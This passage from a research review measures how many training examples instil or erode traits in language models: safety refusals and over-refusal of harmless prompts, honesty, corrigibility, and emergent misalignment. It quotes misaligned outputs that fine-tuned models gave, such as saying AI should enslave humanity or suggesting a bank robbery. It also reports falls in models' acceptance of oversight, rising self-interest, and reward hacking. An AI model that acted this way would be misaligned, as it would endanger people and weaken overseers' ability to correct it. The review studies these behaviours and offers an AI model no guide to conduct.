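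The form of the training answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared answers that contained a refusal statement, a rationale, or both. Its original experiment used 256 safety examples, and further runs used 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The three formats ranked the same with each amount of data, and models trained on rationales alone always refused the fewest safe prompts. This consistency is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single size.

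More safety training can reduce some kinds of wrongful refusal while increasing others. *SafeMol* (2026), a study of a model that works with molecules, found that the success rate of harmful requests levelled off at about 2,000 safety examples. As the number of examples grew, the model refused fewer harmless questions about hazardous molecules but more requests for safe laboratory procedures. Testing only one of these kinds of request would therefore have given a misleading picture of how extra safety training affected over-refusal.

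### Ten examples for a reasoning model

Recent work on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, has used far fewer examples. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B on three publicly available safety datasets. They trained on each full dataset of about 1,000 examples, and also on just ten examples drawn from it.

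| Dataset | Examples | Safe answers, average of three tests | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | Safe XSTest prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 55.1% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 5.7% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 3.1% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 28.8% | 43.8% |
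| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 81.2% |

On the three-test average, ten examples produced most of the improvement that a thousand did. If the results at about 1,000 examples are close to the plateau, the halfway point is around 69%. All three models trained on ten examples passed it, so the half-effect dose would be below ten, but the experiment doesn't show how far below. The paper gives only one result for each set of ten, so another draw of ten could have done better or worse.

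Models trained on ten examples still refused between about half and 70% of the safe XSTest prompts. Models trained on the full R1-ACT dataset refused far fewer. Xie and colleagues explain that their ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, whereas the full dataset also contains harmless ones and trains the model to assess whether a request is harmful. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to the number of examples alone.

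The results differ on BeaverTails, a separate test of 1,000 prompts with its own automatic grader. On this test, training on the full STAR-1 or R1-ACT dataset left the model more harmful than training on ten examples from the same source. The model trained on all of R1-ACT gave safe answers 98.4% of the time on the first three tests but harmful answers 40% of the time on BeaverTails. Any estimate of how many examples harmlessness takes therefore depends on which of these tests one trusts.

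Ten examples may have had such a large effect because the model had already been trained for safety. s1.1-7B was built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant that scored 82.8% on the same three-test average. Learning to reason at length seems to have suppressed much of this earlier safety training, and the ten examples may have restored it. The LLaMA models in Bianchi and colleagues' study started from general pretraining and instructions without safety examples, so they had more to learn from their 500 to 1,000 examples.

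Safety training also damaged the model's reasoning. Across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, its average score fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after 1,000 DirectRefusal examples. In a separate series with 100, 300 and 600 of these examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Accuracy was 29.0% in another of the paper's experiments, which appears to use the same 600-example condition, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The fall was much smaller when Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the training answers in its own words before learning from them. After 1,000 rewritten examples, the model averaged 48.7% on reasoning and still gave safe answers 96.3% of the time.

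The researchers also repeated the DirectRefusal training with QLoRA, a method that uses less memory and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. The results are puzzling. With the unmodified examples, the safety scores matched those of the untrained model to the decimal place on all three tests. With the rewritten examples, QLoRA gave 98.7% safe answers. Either QLoRA barely worked on the unmodified examples or the reported figures contain an error. If the result holds, 1,000 examples can have almost no effect under one training method and nearly the full effect under another.

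The effect of a thousand examples also depends on which examples are used. *R1-ACT* (2025) compared three datasets of that size on another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. After training on SafeChain, the model gave unsafe answers to 66.4% of harmful requests and complied with 98.4% of harmless ones. After STAR-1 the figures were 11.0% and 66.8%, and after R1-ACT they were 17.9% and 69.6%. SafeChain was therefore the best of the three on over-refusal but the worst on harm, so the ranking depends on which is measured.

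*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared models trained on different amounts of data. A model trained on 15,000 safety examples complied with 3.3% of attacks and refused 36.0% of safe XSTest prompts. A model trained on 1,000 examples of the paper's own design complied with 6.7% of attacks and refused 6.7% of the safe prompts. But 100 of the paper's harmless training queries came from XSTest itself. If the paper's best model was trained on any of them, XSTest was an easier test for that model than for the others.

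Selecting which examples to train on can shrink a dataset further. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training several reasoning models on 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak cut the success rate of attacks on them from 19–38% to 1–2.5%. The paper's selection method achieved comparable safety with 700 examples, compared with 5,616 for filtering by a language model and 21,566 for filtering by rules. These last two figures seem to be the number of examples each filter kept. They are upper bounds on the number needed, since a smaller random sample of the 21,566 might have worked just as well.

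### Honesty: learning to admit uncertainty

Honesty includes several behaviours that a developer could train separately, such as admitting ignorance, telling users when they are wrong, and reporting the model's own misconduct. A dataset that teaches the first may not improve the other two, since a model can hedge about facts and still flatter the person asking.

Sadasivan fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 1,085 examples meant to teach it to admit uncertainty, along with related habits such as checking its own work. The method was distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of larger ones. For each example, one model wrote an enthusiastic answer, a second made it more rigorous, a third criticised it, and the second then wrote a final version that admitted any remaining doubt.

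At first the training seemed to have improved both honesty and skill. Besides the large gain in appropriate uncertainty, the model's score on a coding test doubled, from 14.6% to 29.9%. Sadasivan drafted a paper on these results but held it back for a second check, which confirmed neither of them.

The coding test had limited answers to 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the untrained model scored 36.0% and the trained one 28.0%. The longer limit more than doubled the untrained model's score and barely changed the trained model's, so the false gain probably arose because the short limit cut off the untrained model's answers. Sadasivan instead attributes it to the trained model's long passages of reasoning.

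The uncertainty score was flawed in a different way, because the judge, a language model, had used different prompts for the two models and credited cautious phrases whether or not caution was appropriate. With identical prompts, the untrained model scored 12.39 out of 25 and the trained one 12.07.

Larger models did no better. The same method lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on a coding evaluation from 83.5% to 67.7%. Most of the training answers were essays in English, and the model had started to answer requests for code with essays about code. Sadasivan also trained Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 2.3 billion effective parameters, on questions about French cooking. The share of required facts in its answers fell from 45.2% to 37.9%, although the final training answers contained the correct facts. The style was probably easier to learn than the facts because it was the same in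 every example, while the facts were different each time.

Hedging is a poor measure of honesty, as Gemma 4 E2B's answers showed before any training. In 100 answers about cooking, the model sounded confident in 91.4% of the correct ones and 90.5% of the wrong ones. Sadasivan subtracts the first figure from the second to get about −0.9 points. A well-calibrated model would have a large negative score, because it would sound confident far more often when it was right. A model that hedged every answer would score zero, as would one that never hedged. Like harmless lookalikes in tests of harmlessness, this score shows when a model has learned to admit uncertainty but does so everywhere.

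Sadasivan then tried two methods without further training. The first was to turn down parts of the model that seemed to carry the trait, but none of five attempts gave a clean improvement. The second was to predict from the model's internal signals whether an answer was correct, so that a small added component could insert a hedge when needed. The predictor looked promising on the original questions, with a score of 0.683 where 0.5 is chance, but its score fell to 0.516 on new questions of the same kind.

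The training experiments used only one dataset size for the main model, so they don't show whether the problem was too few examples or the wrong ones. If the problem was the uniform style, 10,000 more examples from the same four stages would probably have made it worse. Sadasivan suggests training on tasks with checkable results, such as code that either runs or fails, so that a model gains nothing by just sounding careful.

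### Deference: a plan without a dose

Researchers often discuss deference under the name of corrigibility, which also covers helping the people responsible for a system to inspect and correct it. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) argue that developers should train models towards corrigibility alone, without independent values. They propose several methods, including supervised fine-tuning on example interactions, preference training, and reinforcement learning with a formal score for corrigibility. They also propose testing whether the trait holds in models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The paper is a research plan and reports no training runs, so it gives no number of examples for deference.

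Potham and Harms expect corrigibility to remain stable in larger models because the concept is simple. A simple concept might also take few examples to teach, but that is a separate claim, and testing it would require training models on different numbers of examples.

An appendix to the plan gives labelled short stories as examples of what the training data might contain, to help a language model generate more. In one story, an agent's principal, the person in charge of it, tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the usable tins to a food bank. In another, the agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. The appendix labels both as failures because the agent was pursuing something other than its principal's power to correct it.

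A grader for harmlessness would count that refusal as a success. The two traits can therefore require opposite answers to the same prompt, and a developer who trained on both sets of examples would partly undo the effect of one with the other. Potham and Harms suggest separate technical limits to prevent some harmful actions regardless of what the principal orders, so preventing harm would not depend entirely on the trained disposition.

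A dose series for deference would also need a test for too much deference. A model trained on accepted corrections might give up right answers too readily, or obey people with no authority over it. Researchers would have to test it with mistaken corrections and unauthorised orders, and find the dose at which it began to give in to them. Kaplan's experiments do test whether a model accepts oversight, but the training data was harmful medical advice, so they measure whether bad training weakens the trait. Anthropic's honeypot data came closer to training deference, though the instruction behind it also covered honesty and resistance to unjust rules.

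### The doses side by side

| Study | Trait | Model | Examples | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | Chosen positions on eight subjects | GPT-3, 125 million to 175 billion parameters | 80 | Human ratings rose on every subject |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Refusing harmful instructions | LLaMA 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B | 100 to 2,000, added to 20,000 others | Much less harm by 500 to 1,000; over half of safe lookalikes mishandled at 2,000 |
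| Xie and colleagues | Refusing harmful requests | s1.1-7B | 10 and about 1,000 | Safe answers rose from 38% to at least 88% with 10 |
| Li and colleagues | Refusing harmful requests and answering lookalikes | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,400, half of each kind | 4.4% unsafe answers; 27.7% of harmless requests refused |
| Sadasivan | Admitting uncertainty | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,085 | No gain (12.39 before, 12.07 after, out of 25) |
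| Potham and Harms | Accepting correction and shutdown | 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters (planned) | None | No training runs |

Harmlessness, honesty and deference cannot yet be ranked by how easily models learn them. For harmlessness, Xie and colleagues' result implies a half-effect dose below ten examples, but in a model whose predecessor had already been trained to refuse. Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of examples in models without that training, and they graded harm on a different scale. Admitting uncertainty may take more than 1,085 examples, or no number of such examples may be enough. Sadasivan's models were also far smaller than the others. There is no figure for deference. Ranking the traits would require training all three into the same starting model at several doses, and testing for too much of each trait as well as too little.

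## How much harmful training data does it take to shift a model's conduct?

Researchers have tested harmful training data in more different amounts than most kinds of good data. In two experiments with 6,000 training answers each, between a quarter and nine tenths of the answers had to be bad before the model clearly behaved worse on unrelated questions. The share needed depended on the subject of the answers and on how the researchers questioned the model afterwards.

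### Bad answers on one subject, bad conduct on others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including one that said AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning bad conduct across many subjects that appears after training on a narrow set of bad answers. When they presented the same flawed code as teaching material, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone cannot have caused it.

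The size of the effect depends on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues found misalignment in 20% of answers to eight questions they had picked afterwards as interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Emergent misalignment suits dose-response work because researchers can keep a training question, such as one about a headache, and replace only its sound answer with a harmful one. Experiments on deference don't allow this. The test questions are also far from the training subject, so a change in conduct can't just be the model repeating what it was taught.

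### A quarter for health advice, three quarters for code

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended this work. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They also prepared secure and insecure answers to coding requests.

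The fine-tuned models answered 44 prompts, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the correct sets did not. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones.

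Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500) gave subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75% (4,500). They warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, because earlier work on data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

They also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, for both health and code, while the misalignment score was still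 zero. The same training runs therefore give a threshold of 5% on an internal measure and 25% or 75% on a behavioural one.

Reversing the damage took few examples. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it on good ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, secure code had brought the misalignment score down to 0.1%, and correct health advice had brought it down to 0.5%. (Thirty-five steps of four make 140 examples, though the paper says 120.)

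The figures of 6,000 and 140 do not show that good conduct is forty times easier to instil than bad. The 6,000 was the size of the dataset, and the experiment did not test whether less training on insecure code would have done the same damage. Good conduct was also the model's original state, so the 140 examples may have restored it, much as ten examples seem to have restored refusals in the reasoning model that Xie and colleagues trained. The repair was also incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their starting level after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the broad effect and leaves in place what the model learned from the insecure code.

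Researchers disagree about what these doses measure. Kaplan treats emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier training. If so, the dose measures how firmly that training holds and is little guide to how easily a model picks up a bad trait. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this view, since models that started out better aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), but they add that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found evidence against it when they repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. However, it had not been generally misaligned beforehand, so the fine-tuning could still have eroded its ordinary good conduct.

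### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan tested more doses than the other studies and measured the error at each stage. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers, and its operator can switch this off. The second model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, doesn't have this feature. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen on 6,000 medical answers, setting the share of harmful answers at eleven levels from 0 to 100%. For Llama, the shares were 0, 75, 90 and 100%. Each run went through the data twice and trained a small set of added weights.

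The tests were unrelated to medicine. In the self-interest test, a model answered well if it declined options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. In the oversight test, it answered well if it accepted being stopped or modified. A third test used 35 harmful requests from a public collection. For each prompt, Kaplan compared each model's answer with the answer from a model trained only on correct advice.

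In Kaplan's null test, rises and falls in the self-interest score nearly cancelled out (the average difference was 0.6 points), so the test had no noticeable bias. Its sensitivity varied with the model's starting level. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the good answer about 95% of the time, and the test could usually detect a fall of about 3 points. With reasoning off, Qwen started nearer 85% and its answers varied more, so a fall had to be 6.5 to 8 points for the test to usually detect it. For Llama, which started at about 63%, the fall had to be 8 to 11 points. The test with harmful requests was much less sensitive, and a fall had to be 11 to 23 points.

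The table shows changes in percentage points relative to the model trained on correct advice. The last two rows give the percentage of new medical questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
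| Self-interest, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Oversight, Qwen, reasoning off | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, training data that was up to 75% harmful had no detectable effect on Qwen's answers on self-interest, and the 90% confidence interval at 75% excluded changes larger than about 3 points. A tester who used only this setting would have concluded that harmful training has little effect on Qwen until nearly all of the data is harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. At 100%, the share of good answers on self-interest had fallen from 88% to 45%.

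The 30-point fall for the model trained on 75% harmful answers is the largest of three readings. In two later experiments, Kaplan questioned the same model again without reasoning and measured falls of 21 and 23 points. For the model trained on 100% harmful answers, the three readings were falls of 43, 40 and 39 points. The readings all show a large shift, but the size of the fall in the middle of the curve is uncertain by about ten points.

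A little reasoning hid most of the change. In one experiment, the fall was 21 points without reasoning and 5 with 256 tokens of reasoning, even though this limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully. The fall was 15 points with either kind of filler, compared with 23 with neither filler nor reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. It is uncertain whether filler helps, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no filler gave an interval that excluded zero.

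The model did not seem to be plotting in its reasoning and then covering it up. At 75%, only 6 of 349 replies combined bad reasoning with a good answer. Kaplan offers three other explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The training answers contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model responds when it answers directly.
- Reasoning may give the developer's earlier safety training a chance to reassert itself.
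- Reasoning pushes every version of the model towards the top of the scale, where there is little room for differences. This can't account for the whole gap, since the fall without reasoning was so large.

One could test the first explanation by training on the same harmful answers with reasoning added, then checking whether the shift appears with reasoning turned on.

Internal measurements agreed with the answers given without reasoning. Kaplan used a published method to measure how far each model's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75% harmful data, it had moved 71% as far as in the model trained only on harmful answers, and the self-interest score without reasoning had also fallen by 71% of its total drop. However, training on correct advice alone moved this measure about twice as far as the further shift from adding harmful content, and it did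 not worsen the model's conduct on self-interest. An internal change is therefore weak evidence of harm unless it is compared with the change in a model trained on matching good data. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature seems more specific, since it separated all their misaligned models from the aligned ones. The two studies also differ on small amounts of harmful data, because Kaplan's power-seeking measure had not moved at 7.5%.

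### Two traits under the same doses

Kaplan tested self-interest and acceptance of oversight on the same fine-tuned models, so this is one of the few experiments where two traits can be compared at the same dose of harmful data. With reasoning off, scores fell by 15 points for self-interest and 3 for acceptance of oversight when half the training data was harmful, and by 43 and 17 points when all of it was. These figures suggest that acceptance of oversight is harder to damage.

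But the gap nearly disappears if each trait is measured against its own total fall. Linear interpolation between the tested doses puts the halfway point of the fall at about 60% harmful data for self-interest and about 70% for oversight. That difference is too small to interpret, because most doses had only one training run and the oversight test could not reliably detect changes below about 8 points.

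The wording of the questions also affects the comparison. In a pilot with reasoning on, training on 100% harmful advice lowered self-interest by about 18 points and oversight by about 16. With the new questions written for the main study, the same training lowered them by 12 and 3. The pilot had few questions and wide error bars, and Kaplan had picked these two traits because they moved most, so the effects were likely to shrink somewhat. Still, the two traits fell by similar amounts in the pilot and by very different amounts with the new questions.

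The order of the two traits also did not hold for every training subject. Kaplan fine-tuned both models on risky or prudent financial advice as well, and had a second model grade the answers from 1 to 7. For Qwen with reasoning on, risky financial advice lowered the average grade by 0.71 on oversight and 0.44 on self-interest, whereas harmful medical advice had lowered it by 0.05 and 0.60 respectively. The order did not reverse for Llama, and Kaplan considers the oversight results with reasoning on unreliable, so this is only weak evidence that the order depends on the training data. It is consistent with the harmful advice not being aimed at either trait.

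The study also covers only two small models, two subjects and one method of fine-tuning. Kaplan tested the reasoning-on series on several servers, which adds some error. When Qwen used up its token limit without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. This excludes the longest stretches of reasoning, which may show more of the shift, so the reasoning-on results could understate it. The classifier recognised only 77% of medical answers already known to be harmful, so the measured rates of harmful medical answers are too low.

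Two judge models also rated the questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how easy they were to recognise as tests. Among the 30 self-interest questions, answers to those that looked most like tests shifted no less than answers to the others. Kaplan finds this somewhat reassuring, but it does not rule out that recognising the questions as tests affected all the answers.

### Why the thresholds disagree

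| Model | Harmful material | Test | Lowest share with a clear shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | Health advice | Open questions | 25% |
| GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | Insecure code | Open questions | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Kaplan) | Medical advice | Self-interest, reasoning off | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Kaplan) | Medical advice | Self-interest, reasoning on | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Kaplan) | Medical advice | Self-interest | 75% (the lowest harmful share trained) |

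Every training set in the table had 6,000 examples, but the lowest share of harmful examples that produced a clear shift ranged from 25% to 90%. For one set of weights, changing only the test setting raised that share from 50% to 90%. The difference between GPT-4o and the smaller models may come from the models, the graders or the questions, and these studies can't separate those causes.

#### Subject and format

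Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between health advice and code to the way they generated the data, rather than to anything special about code. They also note that models trained on code tend to reply with code, which their grader did not count as misaligned, so part of the gap may come from how they measured misalignment.

The format of the training data could matter as well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice or unpopular opinions about art, each in a conversational and a code format. The researchers computed the internal direction associated with misalignment in each model and compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the format altered the direction more than changing the subject did. The directions from the medical and art data had a similarity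 of 0.80 when both were conversational, while those from the medical data in its two formats had a similarity of only 0.46.

It can also matter whether the harmful text appears as the assistant's own words. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful advice into prompts without training the model. Broad misalignment stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents, and was about 30 percentage points higher when the same text appeared as the assistant's earlier answers. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question and found no shift in Qwen with reasoning on. But on 75% of those questions Qwen's reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 11 to 15% for the unmodified model without the exchanges, and this may have kept its answers from shifting. Neither experiment shows how many training examples would have the same effect as a prompt.

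The subject of the training data also affects how closely it resembles the test. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on their main test, compared with only 28% of training runs on insecure code. That test includes questions about harm and human safety, which reckless medical advice touches on directly. On a separate test of truthfulness, the two kinds of data damaged a similar share of models, 58% for the medical advice and 50% for the code.

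Spreading harmful data over several subjects does not seem to weaken its effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a model on the same amount of harmful data, about 230,000 tokens, drawn from one, two or four subjects. The model gave misaligned answers 27% of the time after training on four subjects, and 15% on average after training on one. The difference could be chance, but a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to fixed answers, showed a small extra effect from mixing. Harmless data spread over four subjects produced misaligned answers only 1% of the time. All these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

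#### Length of training

The share of harmful data also doesn't measure how long the model trained on it. Schreiber and Goldstein examined this by testing checkpoints during training. They had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they changed its learning rate instead. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Each run went through the examples once, in about 40 steps of 128 examples each.

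Schreiber and Goldstein gave models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, none of which hinted at a harmful ending. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about going after the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein scored the endings from 0 to 10 and counted a model as misaligned only if its endings scored significantly worse than those of its counterpart trained on secure code.

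Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs. For most of the smaller models, 5,400 examples of insecure code were not enough to cause misalignment, so the correct entry for their threshold would be "more than 5,400".

In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task of writing insecure code by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, was still safe at step 8, after about 1,000 examples, and by then it had learned at least 93% of the task in both runs. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 in one run but only until step 12 in the other. The number of examples needed to shift a model may therefore differ by a factor of two between runs on the same data.

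Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long, and that developers can avoid it by stopping early. The evidence is fairly good for insecure code, but "safe" means only that they found no significant difference, so they could have missed a small shift. The early-stopped models were also checkpoints from longer runs, and a run planned to end at step 8 might have turned out differently.

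Medical advice is the exception, because misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39% of the task, and stopping training early never preserved 90% of task performance without misalignment. This may explain why Kaplan saw large shifts in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, while insecure code left most small models unaffected.

Changing the learning rate had a similar effect to stopping early. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, it kept 98% of its performance on the coding task and lost about three quarters of the misalignment. Neither the number of examples nor the harmful share had changed, so a dose counted in examples would have missed the difference entirely. (Misalignment can also arise in reinforcement learning, where counting the dose is harder still.)

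### When the good answers are longer

A difference in the training data unrelated to good or bad conduct can also distort the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in *An Emergent Mirage*, while repeatedly misaligning and realigning a 14-billion-parameter model. They took an existing set of risky financial advice and had GPT-4o write safe answers to the same 6,000 questions. They then trained the model on the risky answers, the safe answers and the risky answers again, testing it along the way on eight harmless questions with 50 replies to each.

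The first phase made the model misaligned, as expected. In the second, misalignment fell sharply within 40 examples, and in the third the model stayed well behaved despite the new risky answers. This apparent resistance from brief training on good advice disappeared when Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with safe and risky answers of matched length, and the third phase made the model misaligned again. In the original experiment, the safe answers had been much longer than the risky ones.

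They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggested. Their summary says that rapid realignment largely disappears once the lengths match, but their detailed results don't quite support this. With matched lengths, the model still realigned soon after the safe training began. Its apparent resistance to being misaligned a second time did disappear.

Nadaf makes this point in reply, and also points out that the difference in length was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated for their own experiment, not in the data earlier studies had used to produce misalignment. Correcting the difference therefore does not undermine those studies. If anything, it makes misalignment look more persistent, since a realigned model can go wrong again. Nadaf adds that Rao and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars.

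Nadaf seems to be right on the narrow question. The artefact explains the immunity, and there is no sign that it explains misalignment or the first realignment. This result doesn't overturn Wang and colleagues' repair with 140 examples, which used different data and a different model. A test with matched lengths would make the evidence for that repair more convincing. But Rao and colleagues showed that a difference in length can reverse a conclusion about how long an effect lasts, and Nadaf accepts that their criticism applies to comparisons between models trained on different datasets.

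The same problem could affect any comparison of two traits. If examples of deference were short ("Understood, I've stopped") and examples of good judgement ran to several paragraphs, a difference in how fast a model learned the two might be due more to length than to the traits. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of repairing bad training data, reduces this risk by asking for replacement answers within 25% of the original length and in the same format and tone. Kaplan matched the length and tone of the prudent financial answers to the risky ones for the same reason, but notes that a different model wrote the prudent ones, so other differences in style may remain.

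## What counts as a dose in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it writes itself, so the number of answers that show a trait depends on how the model already behaves. Papers usually report the dose in steps, but two runs with the same number of steps can contain very different amounts of training on a trait, and some steps contain almost none.

### What goes into a step

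A "step" in reinforcement learning can mean a whole round of training or a single weight update, and *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses the word for both. In each round, the model writes 16 answers to each of 512 mathematics problems (8,192 answers in all), and a program checks whether they are right. The system then divides the answers into 16 batches and updates the weights once per batch. A run of 100 rounds could therefore be reported as either 100 steps or 1,600.

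The learning rate and the size of the reward also matter. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) gave models four points for passing the tests of a coding task and one point for formatting their reasoning correctly, so that the tests would dominate. If a developer gave one point for showing a trait and four for completing the task, the model could train for many steps and mostly learn the task.

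DAPO builds on a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other. Each answer gets an "advantage",

A = (r − mean) / SD,

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the answers to that prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in eight shows the trait and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0, the good answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each bad one about −0.38. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing about the trait, though the step still counts.

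### The starting rate

Suppose a model shows a trait in 1% of its answers and writes eight answers to each prompt. About 8% of the prompts then produce at least one answer with the trait. For a second model that starts at 30%, the figure is about 94%. The second model can learn from about twelve times as many prompts in its first step, so the trait becomes more frequent much faster at the start, even if it is no easier to learn.

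*ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, gives the general formula. With G answers per prompt and a rate p, the chance of getting both good and bad answers is

U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Answers that show the trait | Prompts with both good and bad answers (G = 8) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% |
| 30% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 33.7% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

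The values are symmetrical, so progress per step also slows near the top, and a curve of the trait against steps will tend to be S-shaped for any trait with a yes-or-no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that, at the low end, the chance that a prompt is useful is roughly the group size G times the trait's rate p. A model that gets from 1% to 2% therefore has nearly twice as many useful prompts in the next step.

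The size of the head start depends on the method. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that when a method subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the strength of the signal is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is highest at a pass rate of 50%. By that measure, a model at 30% starts with 21 times the signal of a model at 1%. According to the paper, this describes only the reward's part of the update.

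An average rate can also hide differences between prompts. The table assumes that the model shows the trait equally often on every prompt. If it always shows the trait on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, the average is still 1%, but no prompt gets some answers with the trait and some without. A researcher who wants to predict the early curve should measure the rate on each prompt.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a small experiment whose runs differed mainly in the starting success rate and the number of attempts. A model had to press three coloured buttons in the right order. With the passcode green-blue-red, it succeeded in 60% of its first attempts and reached 100% within eight updates. When the researchers changed the passcode to red-red-green, the model never succeeded in groups of 256 attempts, so it had no success to learn from and its success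 rate stayed at zero. The second passcode isn't obviously harder to learn, and the paper notes that the model might well have learned it after a single success.

Evidence from larger tasks supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that performance was lower when there were more problems on which the model produced no correct answers (a correlation of −0.86). Some of that correlation would appear anyway, since a weaker model fails completely on more problems.

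#### Ways around a low rate

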